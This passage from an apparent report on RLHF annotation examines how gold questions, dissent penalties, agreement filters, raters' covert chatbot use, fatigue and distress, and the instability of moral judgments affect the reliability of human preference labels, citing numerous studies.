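4. If the estimate clears a threshold, the rater receives her base pay plus a bonus. Otherwise she receives only the base pay.

A rater who understands this has a reason to try just hard enough to pass. More gold questions let the client measure effort more precisely, but they also let the rater aim closer to the threshold. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.4. If the rater's effort were fixed and safely above the threshold, the variance would shrink exponentially.

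They also tried gold questions on 90 Prolific workers and compared them with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Workers who got every gold question right were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than workers who missed at least one, and this gap was larger than the gap for the attention checks. So gold questions seem to help identify careless raters, at least where most people would agree on the answer.

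### Checks on questions without an agreed answer

A gold question needs an almost certain answer. If careful people split evenly on the debt question, a client learns nothing about a rater's effort from her choice, so the selection rule leaves such questions out. Passing the check shows that a rater notices when one answer is plainly worse, but the client has to assume that she takes the same care over close moral questions.

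But the reward model's confidence comes from earlier labels, so it may be high for a bad reason. If earlier raters reliably preferred tidy lists, the model could give B a 95% chance of winning, and B would enter the answer key. A rater who chose A out of concern for the wife would then lose credit for the kind of thinking the developer wanted to encourage.

The alternative is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons and count how often the rater agrees. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, derive the chance of agreement on a given pair:

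$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of comparisons that the rater considers carefully (she flips a coin for the rest), $p$ is the chance that a careful rater prefers answer A, and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert does. The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| Comparison | Careful rater prefers A | Expert prefers A | Careful rater agrees with expert | Coin-flipper agrees with expert |
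|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference in quality | 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| Close moral question | 60% | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| Expert's moral view differs from most raters' | 30% | 90% | 34% | 50% |

On the close question, a rater's care makes almost no visible difference. Where the expert's view is unusual, a rater who thinks about every comparison looks worse than one who reads none of them. Even under optimistic assumptions, Liu, Wang and colleagues find that a client would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of the four datasets they examined. They suggest instead showing each rater some comparisons twice and checking whether the answers match. This wouldn't penalise dissent, but it also wouldn't catch a rater who always picks the shorter answer.

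Some projects use gold answers even for subjective questions. For *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts, one of the authors set the gold labels for sentiment and emotion. Annotators learned of their "mistakes" as they worked, and the project discarded annotations that scored below 70%. Annotators given such feedback would gradually learn to read emotions as that author does.

*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) comes closer to moral rating. Its annotators decided whether texts were inappropriate in terms of values, and each set of 50 included ten that an earlier screening had marked as very likely inappropriate. Annotators passed if they rejected more than 95% of these, so someone who rejected everything would pass. Two people also labeled every text and a third settled disagreements, which would probably expose such an annotator. But if the two labels were irreconcilable,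 the researchers replaced the text, which removes the cases where people's values differ most.

### The cost of giving an unpopular answer

A rater who wants to maximise her pay should choose the answer she expects the key to contain. Her own view of the debt matters only as a clue to what the client or the other raters think.

Penalties for disagreement can work well on factual questions. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises an experiment in which John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared many ways of motivating online workers. A penalty for disagreeing with others was one of the two most effective, raising the average number of correct answers from 2.08 by almost half an answer. This makes sense if strangers agree most easily on the truth, but on the debt question they may agree most easily that answer A sounds preachy.

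How much a rater loses by dissenting depends on the penalty. Suppose one task in 20 is a gold question, each miss costs her 50 cents, and she prefers B but thinks there is an 80% chance that the client's answer is A. Choosing B then costs her 1.5 cents more on average than choosing A. That is far less than the 67 cents she gives up for each minute of thought at $40 an hour, and an honest rater might well ignore it.

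If each miss raises her risk of being suspended and losing a week's pay by five percentage points, and she earns $435 a week (the median in the survey of American data workers), choosing B costs her 65 cents on average, about a third of her fee. For a rater who depends on one vendor, that is a good reason to pick the safer-looking answer.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends that developers offer an "unsure" option, track how often raters use it, and not penalise them for it. A gold-question scheme that counts "unsure" as a miss would undermine this recommendation.

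### Filters that remove dissenters

Dissenting labels can also disappear after collection, when a developer removes raters whose answers look unreliable. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested common filters on two datasets that include known spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged the same 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork. Each filter ranked people by some measure of reliability, such as their average agreement with everyone else, and removed those at the bottom.

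On the safety labels, two of the three filters identified spammers better than removing nobody did, but only while they removed less than 10% of raters, and they did best at about 2 to 4%. On the opinion survey, no filter beat removing nobody. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of participants, all of them pushed the average answers away from those of the genuine participants, because they increasingly removed people who simply disagreed.

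The filters also tend to be designed to catch people who answer at random, but most of the real spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. On a question that divides people, a spammer who always clicks the most popular answer agrees with others more often than a careful rater who holds a minority view about, say, secrets in marriage. A filter based on agreement could therefore remove the careful rater and keep the spammer.

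Developers can check for repetition without punishing disagreement. *CEI* (2026), a dataset about what people mean and feel in conversation, flags annotators who choose the same emotion in more than 80% of scenarios. It sends cases of low agreement to an expert for review rather than treating them as evidence of bad work. But researchers may have trouble publishing data that keeps disagreement. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) quotes a curator who complains that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions", but notes that reviewers may still take low agreement as a sign of poor data.

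### Whose judgment the label records

If a rater answers as the client would, that may or may not be a problem, depending on what the developer wants from her. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers don't have time to judge. Under *evidence*, they help the designers find out, for example, whether an answer is harmful or whether the community would think so. Under *authority*, they help decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the people it affects.

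The wording of the task often points to one of these roles. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" for extension and "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" for evidence. A rater could sincerely choose B for the first kind of question and A for the second. If the client scores her against its own gold labels, it is treating her as an extension, whatever the instructions say. When she is an extension, the designers can also overrule her whenever they disagree, so a label she gets "right" only saves them the time of deciding for themselves.

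Developers have mixed these roles. Anthropic relied on its early raters' own intuitions, which suits the evidence model. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote detailed instructions, preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on sensitive content and on comparisons, and acknowledged that they were partly aligning the model to their own preferences. Meta's tests for Llama 2 labelers included "alignment with our sensitive topics guidelines". *Decoding Alignment* (2025), which quotes this, notes that the test may have applied only to people who wrote example answers, not to those who compared answers.

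Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no authority, and that a group can acquire it only if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by it. Few rater pools could meet these conditions. At one point, roughly 20 people produced 80% of Anthropic's data, and they were not a representative sample of the public.

A developer may have good reasons to want extension. Common guidelines make labels consistent, and outsiders can criticise a written rule more easily than thousands of private reactions. The people who wrote the rule may also have spent weeks on questions that a rater sees for three minutes. Laux et al. (2025), in *Better pay, clearer guidance*, argue that developers should test their instructions, because others cannot scientifically review annotation standards without such tests.

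In that case, the moral judgment belongs to the people who wrote the guidelines, and anyone assessing the labels should ask under what conditions *they* worked. Agreement among raters then mainly shows that the guidelines are clear, which is one of the things *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) says high agreement suggests. A clear rule can still be wrong for a case its writers didn't foresee. "Never help a user hide a debt from a spouse" would settle the original question, but it gives a poor result if the wife already knows and doesn't want to see the statements. A rater who notices this has to choose between the rule and her own judgment, and if a gold question is based on the rule, she will be marked wrong for following her judgment.

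Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate questions and decide which role raters should play for each. For the debt question, a developer might ask raters whether each answer follows the developer's policy on deception, how it would affect the wife, and which answer an assistant ought to give. A single click on A combines all three judgments, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

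### Raters who ask a chatbot

A label records no human moral intuition if the rater pastes the comparison into a chatbot and picks the answer it recommends. Per-item pay makes this tempting, because reading the husband's message and two 250-word answers takes more than two minutes, while copying them takes seconds.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific reported using language models for open-ended questions. The figure can't be applied directly to preference labels, because an open-ended question requires writing and a comparison may need only a click. It may also be too low if participants feared losing pay for admitting it. The figure is most relevant to the written justifications that some platforms require, since a language model may have written them.

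Raters who only consult a chatbot may still move toward its answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators worked on subjective tasks, some with on-screen suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't speed up the work, but annotators adopted many of them and felt more confident in their labels, which as a group shifted toward the model's. Because the assistance was open, the study doesn't show how often raters secretly consult a chatbot. It does mean that a rater's confidence, which normally counts in favour of a considered judgment, may come from having seen a chatbot's answer.

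The same study found that models scored much better against labels that the model's suggestions had influenced. A reward model could look accurate for a similar reason. If the raters and the developer both rely on chatbots that favor similar answers, its success at predicting the raters' choices would partly reflect what the chatbots have in common.

Gold questions are unlikely to catch this, because their answers are almost certain and a good chatbot will usually get them right. A rater who delegates everything to a chatbot could pass the check and collect the bonus. The values project with the 95% pass mark let its annotators use search engines and banned language models, but such bans are hard to enforce.

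*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a statistical test that measures how much one rater's labels reveal about another's, beyond what a language model's labels for the same items already reveal. Two people who both read the text should share some reactions that the model doesn't predict, while someone who copied the model's answers should share little else with a human rater. The test needs several people to label the same items, so it can't be used on preference datasets with one label per pair. It could also cast suspicion on an honest rater whose moral views happen to resemble a chatbot's.

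A developer that wants an AI's judgment on the debt question can ask for it openly, as Anthropic did for harmlessness, using a model and principles it chose. If a rater secretly has an AI choose, the developer doesn't know which model the rater used or what the rater asked it, and the dataset still lists the result as a human preference.

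## Fatigue and distress over a long session

Time limits and piece rates affect every comparison a rater makes. A long session could also lead her to answer the question about the hidden debt differently in her sixth hour than she would have in her first ten minutes.

A tired rater may read less closely. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) define the *vigilance decrement* as a fall in sensitivity (people miss more of what they are searching for) or a rise in specificity (they raise fewer false alarms) with time on task. A rater whose attention has dropped might not notice that the items in answer B's tidy list are ways to deceive the wife. If she guesses, her choices move toward 50-50.

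She may instead read everything but decide by a simpler rule, such as "pick the answer that does what the user asked". This is usually what researchers mean by *decision fatigue*. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a gradual shift toward decisions that take less mental effort. A rater who uses a simple rule can be very consistent, so a check for random clicking wouldn't catch her.

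An annotator's mood may also change what seems good to her. After an hour of reading conversations about abuse, she may find it trivial that a man hides a credit card from his wife, or she may judge him more harshly than she otherwise would. Even if she reads carefully and answers sincerely, Rawls would set aside a judgment she made while upset.

### How a rater's state enters the reward model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what such changes would do to a trained model. By a rater's *state* they mean her internal condition while she labels, including her mood, her attention and how well she is regulating her emotions. They start from the Bradley-Terry formula but let the scores depend on the state $s$:

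$$p_s(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_{A,s} - r_{B,s}))}$$

Here $r_{A,s}$ is the score that answer A has for a rater in state $s$. The dataset mixes labels from many states and doesn't record which label came from which, so the developer fits the reward model to the average:

$$\bar{p}(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathbb{E}_s\,[\,p_s(A \text{ preferred to } B)\,]$$

$\mathbb{E}_s$ is the expectation over states, an average that weights each state by how often it occurs in the data. Whether states matter depends on how they are distributed. The table gives three invented cases in which raters' stable preference on the debt question is 70% for A.

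| Case | Who produces the labels | Average share for A | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects cancel | Half from raters in a state where 80% choose A, half from raters in a state where 60% do | 70% | 0.85 |
| Shift in one direction | 60% from rested raters (70% choose A), 40% from strained raters (55% choose A) | 64% | 0.58 |
| State shared by everyone | All from one bad week, in which the whole workforce is in the state where 60% choose A | 60% | 0.41 |

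In the cancelling case, states act like ordinary noise. Each rater's mood is independent of the others', the moods balance around the stable preference, and more labels bring the average closer to 70%. (The balance has to hold for the probabilities. If moods instead moved the score gap up or down by 1 with equal frequency, the average would be about 66%, because a change in the gap matters less when the share is already high.)

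When strain shifts raters' preferences in one direction, collecting more labels doesn't remove the error. If $f$ is the fraction of labels from strained raters and $\delta$ is the change in their preference, the average moves by $f\delta$, here 0.4 × −0.15, or minus six points. Even a million labels would only give a more precise estimate of 64%, when the correct figure is 70%. This is true even if the raters' states are independent of one another.

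A shared state causes trouble for a different reason. Over many weeks, good and bad, the average might still come out at 70%, but a developer who collects all its labels in one week gets that week's mood. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measure the loss with the *design effect*, a standard correction for clustered data:

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters in a cluster, such as one vendor's team, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their answers. With clusters of 200 and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The margin of error on a 70% share grows from about 3 percentage points to about 13. Correlation alone doesn't bias the expected average, but it makes any single collection much less reliable than one from the same number of independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among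 preference raters.

Training can enlarge a small shift in raters' preferences. If strain raises the rate at which raters prefer one answer from 50% to 53%, the gap between the reward model's fitted scores for the two answers changes by 0.12. For an ideally trained assistant, this multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer over the other by $\exp(0.12/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With an assumed $\lambda$ of 0.1, the odds more than triple. The usual check, testing the reward model on held-back labels, wouldn't reveal this because those labels come from the same raters in the same states.

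### A hypothesis and an audit plan

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. They don't claim to have found the effect in any model or dataset, and they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Most of the evidence they cite on strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers see large amounts of violent and abusive material with little support.

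Distress could affect preference labels in two ways. A vendor might move people between safety labeling and preference ranking, so that they bring the strain of one job into the other, though no public evidence shows that this has happened. If it does, a rater's choices should depend on her earlier assignments, even when today's prompts are mild. Preference ranking can also be distressing in itself, when the prompts concern suicide, abuse or violence. In that case, a rater's choices should drift within a session as the share of distressing prompts rises.

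The proposal also predicts that strained raters will favour answers that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate him without conditions, mirror his emotions and stay with them for a long time before suggesting anything. On the debt question, this would mean preferring an answer that dwells on how frightening the husband's situation must be to one that soon turns to talking with his wife. The prediction draws on research showing that people use their own feelings as evidence when evaluating things, and on attachment theory, which holds that distress makes people seek closeness and safety. Neither body of work is about rating AI answers, so this prediction is much more speculative than the arithmetic.

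The first planned study can't test the main claim. It would give 200 prompts to three successive training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user. A positive result would mean that the measurements detect differences in emotional style. Those differences could come from training data or deliberate design, and GPT-4o, not human raters, supplied preference ratings for this model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that linking a style to raters' states would take rater-level data or a controlled experiment.

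### What happens to labels over time

The most relevant measurements come from Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. In their data, 94 Prolific participants each compared up to 20 pairs of AI answers, either as text or as audio. Text sessions lasted 27 minutes on average and audio sessions 47. Participants got faster, and text raters' time per comparison fell by about 16% with every six or so comparisons, but average ratings stayed level. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that longer sessions do not reduce data quality and that sessions of up to an hour are viable.

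That is reassuring for a half-hour session of harmless material, but not for an eight-hour day. Even an hour is longer than the study's average session. The researchers also removed anything offensive or distressing and left out safety and refusal scenarios, so the study provides no evidence about the effects of disturbing content.

A steady average rating is also a fairly weak sign of quality, because a rater who stops reading and gives every answer 70 out of 100 can leave the average unchanged. The only attention check came at the start of the session, when people were fresh. In a follow-up experiment with sessions of about 47 minutes, 10 of 22 participants barely distinguished between answers. The participants had listened to the earlier conversation in a single synthetic voice, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this format had made people disengage or the sample was unlucky.

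Smaller studies point in different directions:

| Source | People and task | What changed over time |
|---|---|---|
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) | 7 students, 60 pairs of short stories over seven days | Pace stayed stable; 3 reported fatigue, of whom 1 said it would have changed their labels and 2 said "maybe" |
| Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* | 3 students, 3,565 tweets in Setswana over about ten weeks | Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60, and runs of identical labels grew longer |
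| Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* | 3 groups of 5 annotators, pairs of AI answers | "Quality degradation" of 0.08 per hour with a binary choice, 0.06 with a five-point scale, 0.03 with Du's own method |

Du's figures are weak evidence for an hourly rate of decline in preference label quality, though a client would find such a rate useful. Each group had only five people, so one person's bad day could produce the whole difference between methods. If quality is scored from 0 to 1, a decline of 0.08 per hour would also lower it by 0.64 over an eight-hour day, which is hard to believe as a general rule.

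The tweet study describes its data in more detail, but it had even fewer annotators, only three. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that labeling speed had no meaningful association with agreement, while the time between annotators' labels mattered much more. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The later batches stretched over weeks and coincided with tests and the end of term. Busy students may have labeled with less care, or each may have been in a different frame of mind on a different day. Agreement of 0.98 is so high that the annotators may also have been talking to each other, although the project had them label independently.

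Average accuracy can hide a sharp decline in one person's work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) draws on a dataset in which people labeled 200 pictures in a row with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got sharply worse. The researchers picked this annotator because of that pattern, so the case doesn't show how common such declines are. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowd workers' quality stayed steady over longer periods, and recommends that clients identify good workers early and then check them less. Clients who did this would miss a good worker whose accuracy dropped late in a session.

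### Decision fatigue in nurses, judges and radiologists

Far more research exists on professionals who make one decision after another. The best-known study found that judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break. The researchers took this to mean that tired judges default to the safe choice of denying parole. Critics have argued that the study probably overestimated the effect, and later studies of judges have had mixed results. Other studies found that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as the day went on. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* explains the usual interpretation, that prescribing is easier because it satisfies the patient and keeps the visit short.

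Large datasets from financial analysis and radiology seem to support the idea that judgment worsens over a long session. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb as they issued more forecasts in a day. *Fatigue in radiology* reports on 8,062 images read by 10 trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Their rate of major discrepancies rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours of a shift. A study of 2.9 million examinations also linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more errors.

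In much of this research, the cases change over the course of the day. Patients who come in late may be sicker, for example. Another problem is that researchers who search enough data for a pattern that fits fatigue will usually find one. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tried to avoid both problems. They studied nurses on Sweden's medical advice line, where the next call goes more or less at random to whoever is working, and fixed their hypotheses and analysis before running the main test.

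Andersson and colleagues expected tired nurses to take in less information and rely more on what they already believed. They therefore predicted that a tired nurse would give her own most common urgency rating more often, and would also rate cases as more urgent, to be safe. The researchers compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who had just started an afternoon shift, and calls before a break with calls after it. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. A pilot analysis of 203,100 judgments by 200 nurses had also suggested no effect. The researchers don't rule out a weaker or more specific effect, but they seriously doubt that decision fatigue is a general feature of making decisions in sequence.

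This is better evidence than most of the studies it contradicts, because the calls were assigned almost at random and the analysis plan was fixed in advance. The radiology findings can still be right, since missing a fracture is a failure of attention, while choosing a habitual urgency rating is following a simplified rule, and a long shift could cause one without the other.

### What carries over to moral comparisons

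None of these professionals was comparing two answers to a moral question, but finding the line in answer B that helps the husband deceive his wife is a little like finding a faint shadow on an X-ray. A rater's attention could plausibly slip late in a long day too. If the slip were as small as the trainees', about one extra error per hundred cases, it would hardly affect a reward model.

The nurses' results are a reason not to assume that late labels follow cruder rules. But a nurse keeps up the effort because she has a patient on the phone and is accountable for what happens next, and a tired rater on piece rates has no such reason. The tiring tasks and memory tasks that Tinghög and colleagues gave students did not significantly change their moral verdicts, though a short laboratory task is a poor substitute for a working day.

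Mood and distress have the least evidence but would matter most for moral labels, because they could push a whole workforce the same way on the prompts where feelings are relevant. The worry is reasonable, but the size of the effect hasn't been measured yet. A client shouldn't discard labels just because someone made them late in the day, but half-hour studies of harmless prompts can't rule out a problem.

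### What a client would need to record

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets available for analysis often include a timestamp for each label and sometimes an identifier for the rater. They usually omit what she saw earlier, how long she had been working and whether she took breaks. A client that wants to look for the problem would have to ask the vendor for at least four things, each linked to a rater identifier:

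| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Position in the session | Whether choices on similar prompts differ between, say, the 5th and the 150th comparison |
| Hours worked that day, on all projects | Whether a rater who seems fresh has just finished six hours of something else |
| Breaks, with their length | Whether choices return to their earlier pattern after rest, as they should if she was tired |
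| Earlier distressing material, with its type and date | Whether choices follow what she saw, even when she hasn't worked long |

Vendors should already have most of this data in their payment and assignment records, so collecting it needn't require more screenshots or logs of mouse movements. If a rater's history of exposure to distressing material is missing, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using the share of sensitive prompts among the rater's recent tasks instead.

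The client should also put the comparisons in random order. If the vendor saves moral questions for the afternoon, nobody can separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of the questions. The date of each label matters too. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied an irritating turn of phrase in research papers, using two annotators who labeled items in random order. One annotator called 5.6% of recent items annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another batch labeled on a different day, while the rate within each batch stayed flat. A log of positions within a session would not have shown that change.

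The three effects should look different in these records. Falling attention should produce more mistakes on gold questions and choices closer to 50-50 on all prompts. A simplified rule should make choices easier to predict from length or layout. A change in mood should appear mainly on emotional or moral prompts and track exposure to distressing material more closely than hours worked. If the pattern of choices doesn't change over the session after the client accounts for the topic, the model that wrote the answers, and any change in instructions, that counts against the hypothesis.

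But a flat pattern means little in a small dataset. A client would need about 960 early labels and 960 late ones on comparable moral prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 64%, the size of the shift in the invented example. The client would need more if the labels came from only a few raters.

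## How to test whether raters stand by their labels

A client without records of raters' sessions can still test the labels by going back to the raters. It can ask a rater the same question again, ask it in different words, or show her the answer she rejected as though she had chosen it and see whether she objects. When researchers repeated a question within about a week, people contradicted themselves between one time in seven and one in three. That much inconsistency is enough to matter for training, though it doesn't mean that most moral labels are arbitrary.

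### Asking the same question again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 choices and took about 22 minutes. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the facts and the patients in a new order each time so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart on average.

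The repeated choices ranged from easy ones, where seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, to hard ones, where the facts split evenly. In one hard choice, Patient A had waited longer (nine years versus seven) and had fewer violent convictions (none versus two), but Patient B had more children (four versus two) and would gain more years of life (15 versus ten).

*Response stability* is the share of times a person gives her most frequent answer when shown the same case repeatedly. Someone who sees the same two patients ten times and picks A eight times has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and did so significantly more often in the harder cases.

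These percentages are easy to underestimate. A rater who flips a coin each time will still give her most frequent answer about 62% of the time over ten presentations, so pure guessing produces a departure rate of about 38%, not 50%. Conflicts are also more frequent than the departure rate suggests when a client asks only twice. A rater who picks A 80% of the time has a departure rate of 20%, but two of her answers will conflict in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

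Participants earned $12 an hour in sessions far shorter than a working day, so moral answers can be unstable without piecework or a long shift. A client that finds unstable labels therefore can't assume that pay is the cause. However, if participants received that rate as a fixed sum per session, as is common in online studies, they could still have gained by hurrying.

Taking longer didn't make answers more stable. Response stability was about 0.08 lower at the slow end of a person's range of response times than at the fast end, after accounting for how hard they found the case and how many facts they used. This is probably because people take longer when they are torn.

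### Changes in how people decide

A person can also change how she weighs the facts. To measure this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in a session, then used the models from two sessions to predict her choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. *Model stability* is the agreement between the two sets of predictions, corrected for chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

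Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the model stability is 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). Some of the disagreement must come from estimating eight weights from only 60 choices, which would make two models differ even for someone who hadn't changed.

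Keswani and colleagues split participants into four groups, at the median on each measure. "Less stable" here only means less stable than the median participant.

| Answers to repeated choices | Model of her choices | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the fact they considered most important |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | The same, but they started out using more facts |
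| Less stable | More stable | 55 | They used many facts throughout and changed little |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | They used many facts and kept changing how much each one counted |

The narrowing in the first two groups has at least two possible explanations. People may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and stopped considering other factors. We can't tell which from their choices alone. Similarly, by her fortieth comparison a rater may always reject the answer that helps someone deceive a spouse, either because she has arrived at a principle or because she has stopped reading the rest of the answer.

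Unstable people were also harder to predict. A neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people in the last group than in the first. With a language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. For the last group, errors usually increased with time since the session that supplied the training data. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because if someone picks A 80% of the time in a given case, even the best possible prediction will be wrong 20% of the time.

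These figures may be somewhat flattering. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the results include only the 404 who kept coming back, and they were probably more conscientious than the rest.

### Whether people had reasons to change

A changed answer would be no cause for concern if the person had thought of a better reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked for evidence that this happens. They had 288 people rate six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later, the same people rated the same dilemmas with the characters' names changed.

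On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The average reversal covered about three and a half points, so most weren't small movements around the middle. A few careless people can't account for the result, because slightly more than half of the participants reversed at least one judgment.

In a third round, 241 of the participants rated the dilemmas again. People who had reversed a judgment were more likely to reverse it again the following week, whereas someone who changes her mind for a reason should usually stick to the new view. About 16% of participants reported changing their minds about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

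Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider whether their results reflect only measurement error. People may hold steady moral views in real life but not take an online survey seriously enough to express them. That would be good news for moral psychology, but it wouldn't help a developer much, because preference labels come from online tasks too.

Comparisons of AI answers may be even less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people prefer answers that use personal information a chatbot remembers about them. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

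This is a very small sample, and the comparisons were more about personal taste than morals. The margin of error would be about 11 percentage points if all 75 comparisons were independent, and it is larger because they came from only ten people. A move to "about the same" also counted as a change. But the difference between "much" and "slightly" suggests that asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer is an easy way to find the labels most likely to change. The researchers tested their models on only the "much better" comparisons, which is a stricter version of Anthropic's early practice of dropping the weakest preferences.

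Repeating a question can reveal guessing and ambivalence, but not a bias that affects the rater the same way both times. If she remembers her first answer, she may repeat it just to be consistent.

### Asking in different words

If a rater reacts to one alarming word in the husband's message about his credit card debt, an exact repeat will probably get the same label. Rewording the message without that word, while keeping the request the same, could reveal the problem.

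Ghafouri and colleagues looked for reworded prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used software to find prompts with similar meanings and judged three pairs to be equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the pair | Average rating, first version | Average rating, second version | Differed by more than 30 points |
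|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

The first two pairs would affect a reward model very differently. More than a fifth of annotators changed their rating of the app prompt by over 30 points, but the average barely moved because the changes cancelled out. For the reactor prompt, the average fell by 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to the version about "ignoring alarms" and 0 to the version about "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". A model trained on such ratings would learn that the second phrasing is more acceptable.

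Three pairs are too few for a general estimate, and it is debatable whether the prompts in each pair are equivalent. One Goldman Sachs prompt is about which degrees are common among senior executives, while the other is about where the CEO went to college. The second reactor prompt mentions maximising power output, which may sound like a legitimate aim to someone who doesn't know what the rest of the sentence involves. No annotator rated exactly the same prompt twice. Some of the 16.7% would probably have changed their ratings even if the wording had stayed the same, so a good rewording test needs exact repeats for comparison.

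A test can also change something that *should* affect the ratings. In four other pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be clearly worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. In 7.9% of cases, an annotator rated the worse prompt more than 15 points lower. One gave the milder cat prompt 100 and the graphic one 6. She may have briefly reversed the scale, but her ratings would mislead a model either way.

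### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of prompts, leaving out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. This result uses a different measure of consistency from the rewording results. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and counted an annotator as consistent if her ratings varied less within a theme than across random sets of her ratings.

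This measure can penalise careful reading. Suppose one annotator gives every prompt about self-harm a 90, while another gives 90 to a request for instructions and 10 to a parent's question about keeping a teenager safe. The second annotator looks less consistent because her ratings vary more within the theme, but she has made a distinction that most people would want a chatbot to learn.

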